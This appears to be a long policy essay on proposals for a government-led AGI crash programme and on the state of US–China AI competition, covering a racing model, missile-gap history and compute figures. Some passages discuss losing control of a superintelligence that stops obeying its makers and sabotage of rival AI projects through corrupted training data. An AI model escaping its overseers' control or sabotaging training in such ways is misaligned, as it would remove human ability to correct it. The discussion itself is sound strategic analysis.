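Aschenbrenner imagined a joint venture between the government, the AI companies and the cloud providers, similar to the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing. He did not expect the army to employ the researchers, though he didn't rule it out. Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars, the companies would merge more or less voluntarily, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site by 2027 or 2028. He suggested that the Senate confirm the project's senior officials, so that the project would not be hidden from Congress as the wartime one was. A later blog post, *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, describes the plan as nationalisation on a scale unknown in peacetime America. That seems too strong, because the companies could still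 sell civilian products later, but the state would control their most valuable asset.

Aschenbrenner presented all this mainly as a forecast. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* accepts his premises about the technology but denies that a government takeover follows from them. *Against Aschenbrenner* makes the more serious charge that such a forecast helps create the danger it describes by persuading people to treat AI as a matter of national defence. His deadline has not passed, but at the end of 2026 the leading American AI companies are still separate, privately controlled and competing with one another.

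### What the commission recommended

USCC's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) contains 32 recommendations, and the commission listed the one on AGI first among the ten it considered most important. It asked Congress to "establish and fund" a programme to race to AGI and acquire it. All 12 commissioners voted for the report as a whole.

Under the proposal, Congress would give the executive branch authority to sign multiyear contracts, along with money for AI, cloud and data centre companies. The defence secretary would also give AI equipment a "DX" rating, the highest priority in the system that lets the government move its orders to the front of a supplier's queue. If a data centre for the project and a hospital both needed a transformer, the manufacturer would have to supply the data centre first. Groves had similar priority for the Manhattan Project during the war.

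The commissioners proposed much less than Aschenbrenner wanted. They named no sum and did not propose merging the companies, and their recommendation included no plan for guarding or controlling the AGI. They wanted the Manhattan Project's urgency and priority access to supplies, but left out government control of the work, which Aschenbrenner considered essential. Under their proposal, a company could receive public money to build AGI and still own the AGI it built.

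The proposal also left its goal unclear. It defined AGI as AI that is at least as good as people in every cognitive domain and that would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. The first half of that definition describes a very capable substitute for human workers, while the second describes something close to superintelligence, which might arrive years later. A manager using this definition would not know when to stop, because it lacks the clear test of success that Groves had.

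### The evidence behind the recommendation

The supporting chapter, USCC's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), contains a lot of evidence that China wants to lead in AI and spends heavily on it, but much weaker evidence that the United States was about to lose. The commission found America ahead in most of the components of AI, including advanced chips, computing power and models. It cited an estimate that Chinese chipmakers were about five years behind in mass-producing the most advanced processors, and quoted Alibaba's chairman, who put Chinese AI companies at least two years behind their American competitors.

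One of the commissioners, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters that China was "racing towards AGI". Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, a critical article published the same day as the report, said the commission offered no evidence for this. The almost 800-page report mentions AGI only a handful of times, always in the recommendation to race for it. The commission had received classified briefings, so it may have known more than it published. But members of Congress would need to see such evidence before funding a programme on this scale, and the commission's public case left claim 1 unsupported.

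The article also lists technical mistakes by the commission, which referred to "ChatGPT-3", a product that never existed, called the company OpenAI a "closed model", and wrote that generative AI can "transmit algorithms into text". These errors suggest that nobody with much technical knowledge checked the chapter, which is worrying in a proposal to reorganise an industry. But they are easy to correct and don't affect the main argument, and the missing evidence about China's goals is a far bigger problem.

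On claim 2, the commission asserted that whoever leads in technologies with first-mover advantages will tip the balance of power, but did not show that AGI is one of them. Its examples from the computer industry conflict. Nvidia has developed CUDA, the software that programmers use to run AI on its chips, since 2004. Each new user makes the chips more attractive, and each chip sold brings more users, so competitors have struggled to catch up. Huawei lost access to the licensed version of Google's Android phone system in 2019, but five years later its own replacement was running on more than 900 million devices. The commission also cited analysts who thought that by June 2024 two Chinese models had roughly matched GPT-4 on some measures, about 15 months after OpenAI released it.

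Congress has not created the programme. In the defence act it passed in December 2025, it took the much smaller step of telling the Pentagon to form a committee to study advanced AI, including AGI. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), a working paper by the commission's researchers, still describes a contest that will shape the balance of power for decades, but it focuses on a different kind of lead. It argues that cheap open models let Chinese factories, logistics networks and robot makers use AI widely, which strengthens China's industry and its AI together. A crash programme for AGI would do little to counter that advantage.

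### How a short lead could become decisive

The strongest case for claim 2 starts from AI that improves itself. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe this case clearly in *Superintelligence Strategy*, although they oppose a race for dominance. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They imagine an AI that does world-class AI research at 100 times human speed. Its owner makes 10,000 copies, which design the next generation without human help. Even if this makes progress only ten times faster, a decade of development would take a year.

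If the United States starts this process six months before China, and progress runs at ten times the normal speed, the American systems will have made five years of ordinary progress by the time China starts. A lead that was once barely noticeable could then matter in a war. In Sytsma's simulations, a modest economic lead sometimes grew into dominance even without AI that improves itself. Self-improving AI would open the gap much sooner.

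But China is still only six months behind, so if its systems then improve at the same rate, it will reach any given level of capability six months after the United States. The American lead becomes permanent only if the gains keep accelerating, China cannot repeat them, or the United States uses those six months to stop China from following.

*The Manhattan Trap*, by Katzke and Futerman, argues that superintelligence would give a state a decisive military advantage only if it produced a very rapid jump in military power and defeated nuclear deterrence. If capabilities improve gradually, other states can keep up by building their own systems, and the leader cannot simply dictate to a country that can still retaliate with nuclear weapons. A sudden jump is possible, but a lead in today's commercial models is poor evidence that one will happen.

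### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman accept the assumptions of people who want to race, but argue that racing is still a mistake. They suppose that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and care most about their own survival. Under those assumptions, an American project would threaten China's survival even if Washington had no plans to attack, so China would have a reason to strike the data centres before the project succeeded.

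Katzke and Futerman consider three reasons China might not attack an American project, and find a problem with each. China might not realise what superintelligence could do, but then it would not be racing, and America would not need to race either. America might hide the project, but the data centres would be too large to conceal. Or China might hold back because it expects to win, but then the race would be very close, and America would not have the comfortable lead that was supposed to make its project safe.

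The same assumptions imply that losing control of the AI would be more dangerous. A system that could defeat every army would also threaten its makers if it stopped obeying them. Since a decisive advantage probably requires very fast improvement, engineers would have little time to adapt their methods of control. Katzke and Futerman argue that anyone who believes the case for racing should consider such a failure more likely than other people do, though they do not estimate its probability.

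Even an obedient superintelligence would endanger democracy. An official or company that could use it to overpower foreign armies could also use it to overpower opponents at home, and a secret crash programme would give the public little chance to set limits beforehand. If winning the race is meant to protect liberal democracy, this danger is an argument against the project.

Aschenbrenner anticipated much of what these critics say. He accepts that governments will be strongly tempted to strike first. He argues that private development would endanger democracy more than a government project, because American courts, elections and military traditions have restrained the government for centuries, whereas nothing comparable restrains a company's chief executive. This is a good argument for public control if someone is going to build superintelligence anyway, but a weaker one for building it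 quickly.

He also rejects a treaty as an alternative. When the United States and the Soviet Union cut their arsenals in the 1980s, each kept thousands of warheads, so cheating would have gained either side little. But if a few months' lead in AI brings total victory, each side has to worry that the other will cheat to get it.

Katzke and Futerman answer with the trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does. Their example makes sense only if the column player's payoff is listed first. Read that way, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Let *p* be the probability that the rival holds back. Holding back is then worth 10*p* on average, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Holding back is better whenever *p* is above one in nine, so inspectors would not have to be close to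 perfect.

That result depends on the payoff of 2 for racing alone. If the payoff were 9, a country should hold back only if it thought its rival was at least 50% likely to do the same. Above 10, racing would be the better choice whatever the rival did, and the trust dilemma would become a prisoner's dilemma. Aschenbrenner thinks winning alone would be worth a great deal, because the winner could secure democracy and set the rules for everyone else. Katzke and Futerman think it would be worth little once the risks of war, lost control and tyranny are counted. They disagree about treaties mostly because they disagree about this payoff, which nobody can reliably measure.

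### What the winner would do next

In *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, the essayist Gwern Branwen asks what the United States would do with its lead if it got AGI a year or two before China, and China's leaders saw that it worked and started a crash programme of their own.

Gwern considers four things America could do after winning the race. It could use its AI to hack and cripple the Chinese programme, seek a worldwide ban and enforce it with air strikes on the Chinese mainland, license the technology to China in return for good behaviour, or do nothing and enjoy a year of rapid growth before China caught up. He doubts that an American government would choose the violent options, which he compares to calls in the early Cold War for a surprise nuclear attack on Moscow. Such an attack might have preserved the American nuclear monopoly, but no president was going to order it. He thinks the peaceful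 options would waste the victory.

Aschenbrenner proposed that America offer China a deal once it was clear that America would win the AI race. China would accept limits on its own AI, and in return America would share the peaceful benefits and promise not to interfere in Chinese affairs. He pointed out that the United States had slowed the spread of nuclear weapons by offering help with civilian nuclear power to countries that gave up the bomb.

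The history of nuclear weapons supports this plan less than he suggests. The Soviet Union refused the Baruch Plan in 1946, when only the United States had the bomb. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970, after the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China had tested their own bombs, and it restrained smaller countries rather than America's main rivals. China might be more willing to negotiate if it faced certain defeat, but it would also have more reason to doubt that a country about to gain complete military superiority would keep its promises.

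Hendrycks and colleagues expect rivals to sabotage any project that seems likely to bring one country dominance. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A rival would begin by spying. It might then corrupt training data or make chips fail more often, which engineers could mistake for ordinary faults. If that did not work, it could openly attack the computers or their power supply, and finally bomb the data centre. Burying the site would make construction take three to five times as long and would not keep out hackers or disloyal staff.

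"Superintelligence Strategy" criticises the commission's proposal by name. The paper describes a desert compound, easily visible to satellites, where researchers, many of them Chinese citizens, try to build superintelligence and gain power over the world. The commission had not recommended a compound or a plan for world dominance, so this is partly a criticism of Aschenbrenner's version. But a foreign government would probably care little about the difference if it saw Congress fund a race to build AI that surpasses people at everything.

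Hendrycks and colleagues still want America to compete, with more chip factories at home and wider military use of AI. They oppose only an attempt to leave rivals defenceless. For the threat of sabotage to deter such an attempt, a rival has to notice the danger in time, and a breakthrough in software is much harder to see than a building. The rival also has to be confident that attacking a data centre will not start a larger war. Several American companies openly say they want to build superintelligence, and no government is publicly known to have crippled one of their projects. This is only weak evidence against MAIM, because a successful covert attack would look like an accident and rivals may not think that any company is close enough yet.

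### A model of the race

Aschenbrenner and his critics agree that a close race makes developers careless. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modeled this problem mathematically in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). Each team in the model has a given level of capability and chooses a safety level from 0 (no safety work) to 1 (complete safety). Safety work slows a team down, so its safety level is subtracted from its capability, and the team with the highest result wins. The probability that the winner's AI is safe equals that team's safety level. If the AI is unsafe, everyone gets a utility of 0.

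A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely and 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely, where *e* stands for enmity. The teams do not mind who wins when *e* is 0, but when *e* is 1, each team thinks a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that two teams know each other's capability, the leader is ahead by 0.3, and *e* is 0.5. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.8, the follower can win by choosing just under 0.5, for an expected payoff of almost 0.5. Letting the leader win would give it only 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.4, so the follower cuts its safety and the leader has to respond. If the leader chooses 0.6 instead, the follower would have to go below 0.3 to win, for a payoff of less than 0.3. It can get 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.3, by letting the leader win, so the leader is secure. In general, the highest safety level at which the leader is secure is its lead divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1.

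| Enmity (*e*) | Leader's safety | Follower's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 40% |
| 1.0 | 0.3 | 0 | 70% |

The leader is equally far ahead in every row. Only the level of rivalry differs, and that difference turns a safe project into one that will probably end in disaster.

The model also supports Aschenbrenner's claim that a healthy lead makes the race safer. With *e* at 0.5, a lead of 0.5 instead of 0.3 would remove the danger. But when each side regards the other's victory as a catastrophe, the leader needs a lead of 1, enough to take every safety precaution and still finish first. An American project that widened the lead but convinced China that defeat would be catastrophic could easily leave everyone less safe.

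These percentages are illustrations, not forecasts. Armstrong and his co-authors assume that the first team to finish takes everything, so their model cannot test claim 2. They also assume that safety work always slows a team down, although some of it makes a product more reliable and easier to sell. The teams choose once and cannot sign agreements, steal from or sabotage each other, the three actions that Aschenbrenner, Hendrycks and Katzke argue about most.

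### One national project or several companies

Armstrong and his co-authors also found that danger tends to rise with the number of teams. This supports the part of Aschenbrenner's proposal that calls for merging the American companies, and it gives people who want to slow AI down a reason to consider a national project. A company that pauses today may lose its customers to an American competitor within weeks. The head of a single project could delay a training run by three months without that worry, and foreign inspectors would have fewer places to check.

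The model shows how much a merger might help. Suppose that the leading American company is 0.1 ahead of another American company and 0.3 ahead of China, with *e* at 0.5 throughout. The leader can maintain a safety level of only 0.2. If the American companies merge and are no more capable together than the leader was alone, their nearest competitor is China, and the safety level rises to 0.6. But if the merger makes the rivalry with China total, so that *e* rises to 1, the safety level is only 0.3, which is slightly higher than before the merger but loses most of the gain.

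A single project would be easier to stop only if someone in charge wanted to stop it. The Manhattan Project had one commander, and it continued after losing its original purpose. A secret AI project could do the same, because outsiders would know too little to press for a halt, so the rules for stopping would need to be set before the project began. The commission proposed none. Aschenbrenner did want checks and balances, but admitted that hardly anyone had worked out what they should be.

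## Whether China is running the same race

Aschenbrenner and the commission both assumed that China was racing for AGI or soon would be. American officials made a similar assumption in the missile gap of 1957–61, Belfield's second example, when they overestimated the Soviet Union's long-range missile force. Declassified records show what they believed, what they had started to build before they learned they were wrong, and how they learned it.

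### The missile gap

The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile in August 1957 and used a rocket of the same design to launch Sputnik, the first satellite, that October. In November, a committee of outside experts warned President Dwight Eisenhower that American bombers might be almost defenceless against a missile attack by 1959. In August 1958, the intelligence agencies expected the Soviets to deploy their first missile in 1959, and estimated that they could have 100 about a year after that deployment and 500 within two or three years of it.

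Analysts had little evidence. U-2 spy planes photographed only part of the Soviet Union, and the flights ended when the Soviets shot down one of the planes in May 1960. The analysts therefore estimated how many missiles Soviet factories could make, and tended to assume that the factories would make them. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, encouraged the mistake by boasting that his country was turning out missiles like sausages. In August 1960 the army and navy still expected the Soviets to have about 50 missiles by the middle of 1961, while the CIA expected 150 and the air force 200.

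That same month, the air force recovered the first film from Corona, an American spy satellite. The film covered more Soviet territory than all the U-2 flights combined. Later missions found hardly any missile sites where analysts had expected them, and in September 1961 the agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. That was still too high, and the figure of four that Ellsberg remembered was about right.

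By then the United States was building missiles quickly. Eisenhower had sped up several programmes, and John F. Kennedy had campaigned for president in 1960 on closing the gap. Kennedy's defense secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters within weeks of taking office that there was no gap, and the White House disowned the remark. In March 1961 Kennedy asked Congress for more missile submarines and for the capacity to make Minuteman missiles twice as fast. By 1967 the United States had 1,054 land-based missiles and 656 on submarines.

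The Soviet Union had built few of its first missiles because they were slow to fuel and easy to destroy, but it was developing better ones. By about 1970 it had more land-based missiles than the United States. The American build-up was one reason for this, though probably not the only one. The officials who feared a Soviet missile force were right that the Soviet Union wanted one, though they misjudged its size and timing.

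The analysts' main mistake was to assume that a rival intended to do whatever it was capable of doing. The same mistake is possible with China. It has excellent engineers, plenty of electricity and an official ambition to lead in AI, but none of these is evidence that its government wants AGI. Researchers today have far more evidence of a rival's intentions than the CIA had in 1958, partly because the Chinese government publishes its plans.

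### China's plans for AI

The State Council, China's cabinet, issued its New Generation AI Development Plan in July 2017. The plan aimed to make China a world leader in AI by 2030, with a core AI industry worth 1 trillion yuan, or about $150 billion. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* identifies the plan as the source of American fears of losing such a race. But the plan did not include AGI among its targets, and Chan describes it as a programme for putting AI into factories, hospitals, laboratories, schools and government offices. It had no single budget, and ministries, provinces and state investment funds each paid for parts of it.

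In August 2020, while the United States was pressing the Chinese company ByteDance to sell its video app TikTok, China added several AI technologies to its list of restricted exports, including the kind of algorithm that recommends videos to users. The restrictions show that Beijing already regarded some of its AI as too valuable to export freely, but they provided no funding and are poor evidence about whether China is pursuing AGI. Chinese companies have still been able to distribute open models around the world. By 2026, according to Chan, Chinese models had overtaken American ones in total downloads on sites such as Hugging Face, where developers share models.

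The best evidence for official interest in AGI dates from April 2023, five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The Politburo, the Communist Party's senior leadership, called for attention to the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng*, the standard Chinese term for AGI. The Chinese term is less specific than the English one. Transformer translates it more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", which could mean a system as capable as a person or just one with many uses. The Politburo set no budget or deadline for developing it.

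The State Council set out its main current AI programme, AI Plus, in August 2025. The targets are 70% penetration of AI agents and AI-equipped devices by 2027 and 90% by 2030. The programme follows the pattern of Internet Plus, a 2015 programme to bring the internet into traditional industries. The AI Plus text does not mention AGI or superintelligence. Funding comes through many channels. One of the largest is a new $138 billion national venture capital fund, which invests in a range of technologies, with robots and other AI-controlled machines as a key target.

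China's 15th Five-Year Plan, which was released in March 2026 and guides policy until 2030, commits the country to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". For semiconductors, by contrast, it calls for "extraordinary measures" to overcome American export controls. Chinese officials choose the wording of these plans carefully because ministries and provinces use it to decide what to fund. The difference in wording would probably lead a provincial governor to fund chips rather than AGI.

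### State mobilisation and chip-making machines

China has its own precedent for a crash programme. The effort usually called "Two Bombs, One Satellite" gave it an atomic bomb in 1964, a hydrogen bomb in 1967 and a satellite in 1970. The Soviet Union helped at first but withdrew its experts in 1960. In 1962 the party put a commission led by Premier Zhou Enlai in charge, with authority over ministries, factories and the army, much as Groves had over American contractors and laboratories.

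Chinese officials use the term "whole-nation system" for concentrating the country's money and people on one goal, which China has done to win Olympic medals as well as to develop weapons. In September 2022, a party commission chaired by Xi Jinping approved using a "new" whole-nation system, with a larger role for companies, to develop core technologies that China could not reliably buy abroad.

The clearest recent example is in chip manufacturing. The most advanced chips require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which use light of very short wavelength to print circuits on silicon. Only the Dutch company ASML sells these machines, and it is barred from selling them to China. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype that could produce the necessary light but had not made a working chip, and that the government wanted it to do so by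 2028. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, a study for the research institute Epoch AI, Somala and Bye (2026) think Chinese EUV machines are unlikely to be ready until after 2030.

Until then, Chinese manufacturers have to use older machines and print the same layer in several passes, which ruins more chips and raises the cost of the rest. Huawei, the country's leading designer of AI chips, coordinates the factories and toolmakers that are trying to replace foreign equipment. They hope to increase production of advanced chips from 20,000 to 100,000 wafers a year within one or two years. A wafer is a silicon disc that a factory cuts into many chips.

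Chan calls the effort "Manhattan Project-like", and the description fits it better than it fits most AI programmes. The state chose one industrial obstacle, gave a single company a coordinating role and accepted very high costs. China can therefore run a crash programme, and it has chosen to run one for chips. Chips would help with AGI, but also with factory robots, weapons and phones, so the programme does not show which of these the government wants most.

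### Adoption or AGI

People who study Chinese policy often conclude that Beijing mainly wants AI to be adopted. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, told Transformer that the Communist Party asks what a technology can do for its economic, political and social goals five years from now. He also argues that a state trying to build AGI would need to gather scarce chips in one place, and that China has made no concerted move to do so. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, thinks adoption suits China because it has strong industry, a lot of specialised data and many mid-level engineers.

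Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke reached a similar view in The Wire China. They found that most of China's influential policy advisers did not expect AGI soon and thought present methods were promising but probably inadequate for reaching it. Some prominent Chinese scientists think that an AI needs a body before it can become generally intelligent. One of them is Andrew Yao, the country's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. Someone who believes this would invest in robots before larger data centres.

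The chief executives of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba, however, have all said that they want to build AGI, and they name chips as an obstacle. In *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, testimony to the Senate, Greg Allen of the think tank CSIS quotes Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek, who said in 2024 that money had "never been the problem" and that bans on advanced chips were. In 2025, a vice-president of Tencent's cloud business called the shortage of chips and computing resources the "most severe problem". Allen considers it possible, and perhaps even likely, that China would have built the first cluster of a million AI chips if the United States had not restricted sales.

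Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues more broadly that the Communist Party badly wants to lead in AI and that China is the only other country with well-funded, highly talented laboratories pursuing the frontier. It says only a shortage of compute keeps those laboratories behind. Anthropic competes with Chinese companies and would gain from the restrictions it recommends, so its account needs checking against other sources, though the Chinese executives agree about the chip shortage. The paper does not claim that Beijing has a project to build AGI, and it warns that the word "race" wrongly suggests a finish line.

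Some Chinese engineers now describe the contest much as Americans do. Irene Zhang's *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (2026) reports on a blog post by Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher, that spread widely in China in September 2026. Liu expected AI to match his ability to write low-level code for chips, his speciality, within six months to a year. He kept working because he thought other companies would build the same systems if he stopped, and felt that he had "no choice but to join the cruel arms race". He wrote that control of the most advanced AI by Anthropic, an American company, would be as serious as Hitler getting the atomic bomb first, which refugee physicists had feared in 1939. Liu is one employee and DeepSeek has not endorsed his post, but readers on Chinese technology forums overwhelmingly supported him.

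These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Sheehan and Ng describe the government, while Allen and Anthropic rely mostly on evidence about the companies. Chinese companies are competing with American ones to build the most capable models, and at least three of their leaders want AGI. The government wants AI used in as many industries as possible and is making an all-out effort only on chips. There is no public evidence of a Chinese state programme for AGI like the one the commission proposed for America.

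It is harder to know what Beijing would do with more chips. A government that preferred adoption would probably behave today like one that wanted AGI but lacked the means, since both would promote cheap models and spend heavily on chip factories. One hint is that Chinese companies seek frontier compute when they can get it. Alibaba and ByteDance train their best models on restricted American chips in South-East Asian data centres, according to the Financial Times, which Anthropic cites. If Chinese factories eventually make enough advanced chips, the state will show its priorities by gathering them for one very large project or letting them spread through the economy.

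Claim 1 is therefore partly true. China and the United States are in a commercial contest over models, but there is much less evidence that their governments are racing for AGI. The argument for an American state crash programme depends on that race between governments. The commercial contest is enough to justify concern about losing customers abroad, or about the Chinese army, which already buys commercial AI. Anthropic reports that the army has used DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles, which doesn't require AGI.

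### How far behind Chinese models are

The usual way to measure how far one model is behind another is to take its score on a set of tests and count the days since a leading model first reached that score. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, did this on 3 December 2026, using an index that puts models from different years on a common scale. The best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with a score of 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The best closed model on sale, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

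A gap measured this way grows by one day every day until the follower releases a better model. The gap was only 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the closed models and about three months behind Kimi.

Raschka compared only models that the public could use. American companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they had not released. Anthropic says some Chinese companies have also begun to keep their best models private. The gap between the two countries' best models, including unreleased ones, could therefore be larger or smaller than three months.

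Chinese models are further behind in cybersecurity. For Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026), Barry combined results from hacking tests into one score. The best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored about as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. In July, the UK's AI Security Institute had estimated the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025, according to its *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Moonshot published Kimi's weights after Barry's comparison, so his figure may be out of date.

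A model that is half a year behind can still do a lot of damage. Researchers at Epoch AI had GLM-5.3 study published security fixes for Firefox and build attacks from them before the fixes reached users. It broke into six recent versions of Firefox without human help, for about $1,000 each, but the researchers couldn't repeat this with Chrome.

A lag in months does not show how much less a follower's model can do. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) offers a way to convert the lag into a difference in capability, using data from the evaluator METR. METR measures how long tasks would take a skilled person and finds the length at which a model succeeds half the time. For closed models, this length has doubled about every 5.5 months. Mozilla estimated that open models were 4.4 months behind, so closed models could handle tasks about 2^(4.4 ÷ 5.5), or 1.74, times as long. When the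 best closed model could manage a 12-hour task, the best open one could manage a task of about seven hours.

It is unclear whether the gap is closing. In *Prediction* (June 2026), Dborin plotted the lag of open models on one popular index and found that it had shrunk steadily since 2024. The trend line, extended forward, reached zero on 3 December 2026, the same day that Raschka found a gap of 93 days on a related index. Dborin did not take his forecast seriously. He repeated the analysis on 18 separate tests, and the average lag stayed just under five months throughout. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that a single set of tests can mislead because people design each test for the models of its time, and it stops separating the best models once most of them do well on it.

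Other estimates are higher. Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, puts the American lead at six to nine months, and Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned in November that it could reach nine. RAND's May 2025 commentary *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* predicted that Chinese models would draw level that year, but they still had not by December 2026. Overall, the measurements suggest that the best Chinese models are three to seven months behind, depending on the task.

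### Compute, money and electricity

The United States has a much larger lead in physical resources. Most of the best figures come from Epoch AI. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports where the world's AI chips have gone, and *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates the size of a leading Chinese data centre. The electricity figures are from ARI's *The Weakest Link*. Because chips differ greatly in speed, researchers often count them in H100 equivalents. One unit is the computing power of an H100, a chip Nvidia introduced in 2022.

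| Measure | United States | China | Ratio | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of AI compute added worldwide since 2022 | 72% | about 10% | 7 to 1 | Bogaart and colleagues |
| AI chips made in 2026 | about 6 million (Nvidia) | 1.5 million (Huawei) | 4 to 1 | Somala and Bye |
| Combined power of those chips | | | about 25 to 1 | Somala and Bye |
| A leading data centre, in H100 equivalents | about 1.1 million (Colossus 2) | 81,000 (Horinger) | 14 to 1 | Cottier and Bye |
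| Planned capital spending per company per year | about $162 billion (average of four) | about $18 billion (Alibaba) | 9 to 1 | Chan |
| Electricity used by all data centres, 2024 | 184–231 TWh | 140 TWh | about 1.5 to 1 | ARI |

The 25-to-1 ratio for chips is so large because Huawei makes fewer chips than Nvidia and each one is slower. Huawei's main AI chip for 2026 has about half the computing power of Nvidia's H100 and a seventh that of its B300. Somala and Bye expect Huawei to stay about four years behind Nvidia until 2030. Huawei plans to compensate by linking 8,192 chips into one system, while Nvidia links 72 at very high speed. However, chips that are far apart in such a large system exchange data more slowly. The ratio compares only Huawei and Nvidia, so it excludes China's Cambricon, which planned to make 500,000 chips in 2026, and the Google and Amazon chips that American AI companies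 use.

Like Corona, the data centre estimate relied on satellite photographs. Cottier and Bye bought images of Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, and counted the cooling units on and around the buildings. Chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat, so the cooling equipment shows roughly how much power they can use. Four buildings had dense cooling, enough for 286 megawatts. Blurred fan blades and a plume of water vapour suggested that some of the four were operating, and the researchers concluded that three were. They then used Epoch AI's own estimates of Huawei's chip sales to work out which chips were probably inside. Their estimate was 81,000 H100 equivalents, with a range of 36,000 to 141,000. Even the top of that range is about an eighth of the computing power of Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data centre, which SpaceX runs in Tennessee.

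Horinger is probably one of the largest such sites in China. Cottier and Bye searched the country's main data centre regions and found only two other sites that probably match or slightly exceed it in size. A much larger site would be hard to hide, because its cooling equipment would show up in the same kind of photograph.

The figures for shares of compute are less certain, because chips do not always stay where they are sold. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, estimate that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts ended up in China, several times the capacity of Horinger. Chinese companies also rent computing power abroad, which a count by country misses. Still, other estimates are close to Epoch AI's. Wang puts the American advantage at about seven to one, and Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, at about nine to one.

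Spending is even harder to compare, because Alibaba is only one of several large Chinese investors, and state funds and local governments also pay for data centres. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) expected companies and governments worldwide to spend almost $1 trillion on data centres in 2026, about $670 billion of it by the biggest American technology companies. The remaining $330 billion or so is a rough upper limit on Chinese spending, since it also covers smaller American companies, Europe and the Gulf states.

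China has the advantage in electricity. It added more than 540 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2025, about 80% of it solar and wind, and in the past four years it has added as much capacity as the whole American grid has. Solar panels and wind turbines run at full power only part of the time. If they averaged a fifth of their maximum output, the ones China added in 2025 would generate about 750 terawatt-hours a year, more than the 426 terawatt-hours the International Energy Agency expects all American data centres to use in 2030.

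*In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026) suggests that this electricity could help China narrow the gap in AI. It helps mainly by making inefficient chips affordable to run. A company with cheap electricity can use two slow chips where an American rival would use a fast one, if it can get them. At present, Chinese companies are shorter of chips than of electricity. The two countries' data centres already use fairly similar amounts of electricity, but much of that goes to ordinary computing, and the gap in AI compute is many times wider than the gap in electricity use.

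### Why the model gap is so much smaller

New AI computing capacity worldwide has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, a country with a ninth of America's compute is about 2.4 years behind, yet the best Chinese models are only months behind. Several things explain the difference, and not all of them involve breaking rules.

National totals exaggerate the difference between individual companies. America's compute is divided among several leading developers, and Parrack estimates that one of them has about 3.5 times as much as a Chinese counterpart. Most companies also use much of their compute to serve customers. Suppose an American company has chips equal to a million H100s and uses 10% to train its next model, while a Chinese company has the equivalent of 200,000 and uses half. Both would train on the equivalent of 100,000 H100s. The Chinese company would have much less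 left for customers and experiments, but tests of the finished models would not show that.

Extra compute also has diminishing returns. Researchers can run more experiments at once, but many experiments depend on the results of earlier ones. Parrack estimates that 3.5 times the compute makes research only about 1.9 times as fast, which is close to the square root of 3.5. If the same rule held, a ninefold compute advantage would make research about three times as fast.

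Chinese companies have worked hard to use less compute. Many of their models have a "mixture of experts" design, in which each word passes through only the few parts of the network most relevant to it, so a very large model takes little more compute to run than a small one. The companies also store the model's numbers with fewer digits, which saves memory but loses some accuracy. American companies use these methods too, but Chinese companies need them. A follower can also save compute by skipping approaches that the leader has already tried and dropped.

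The most disputed method is distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. A company that wants a better coding model could send a rival's model a million programming problems and train its own model to imitate the solutions. That costs far less than discovering good solutions by trial and error. American companies forbid others from distilling their models, and Anthropic accuses Chinese laboratories of using thousands of fraudulent accounts to do it. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have reported similar campaigns.

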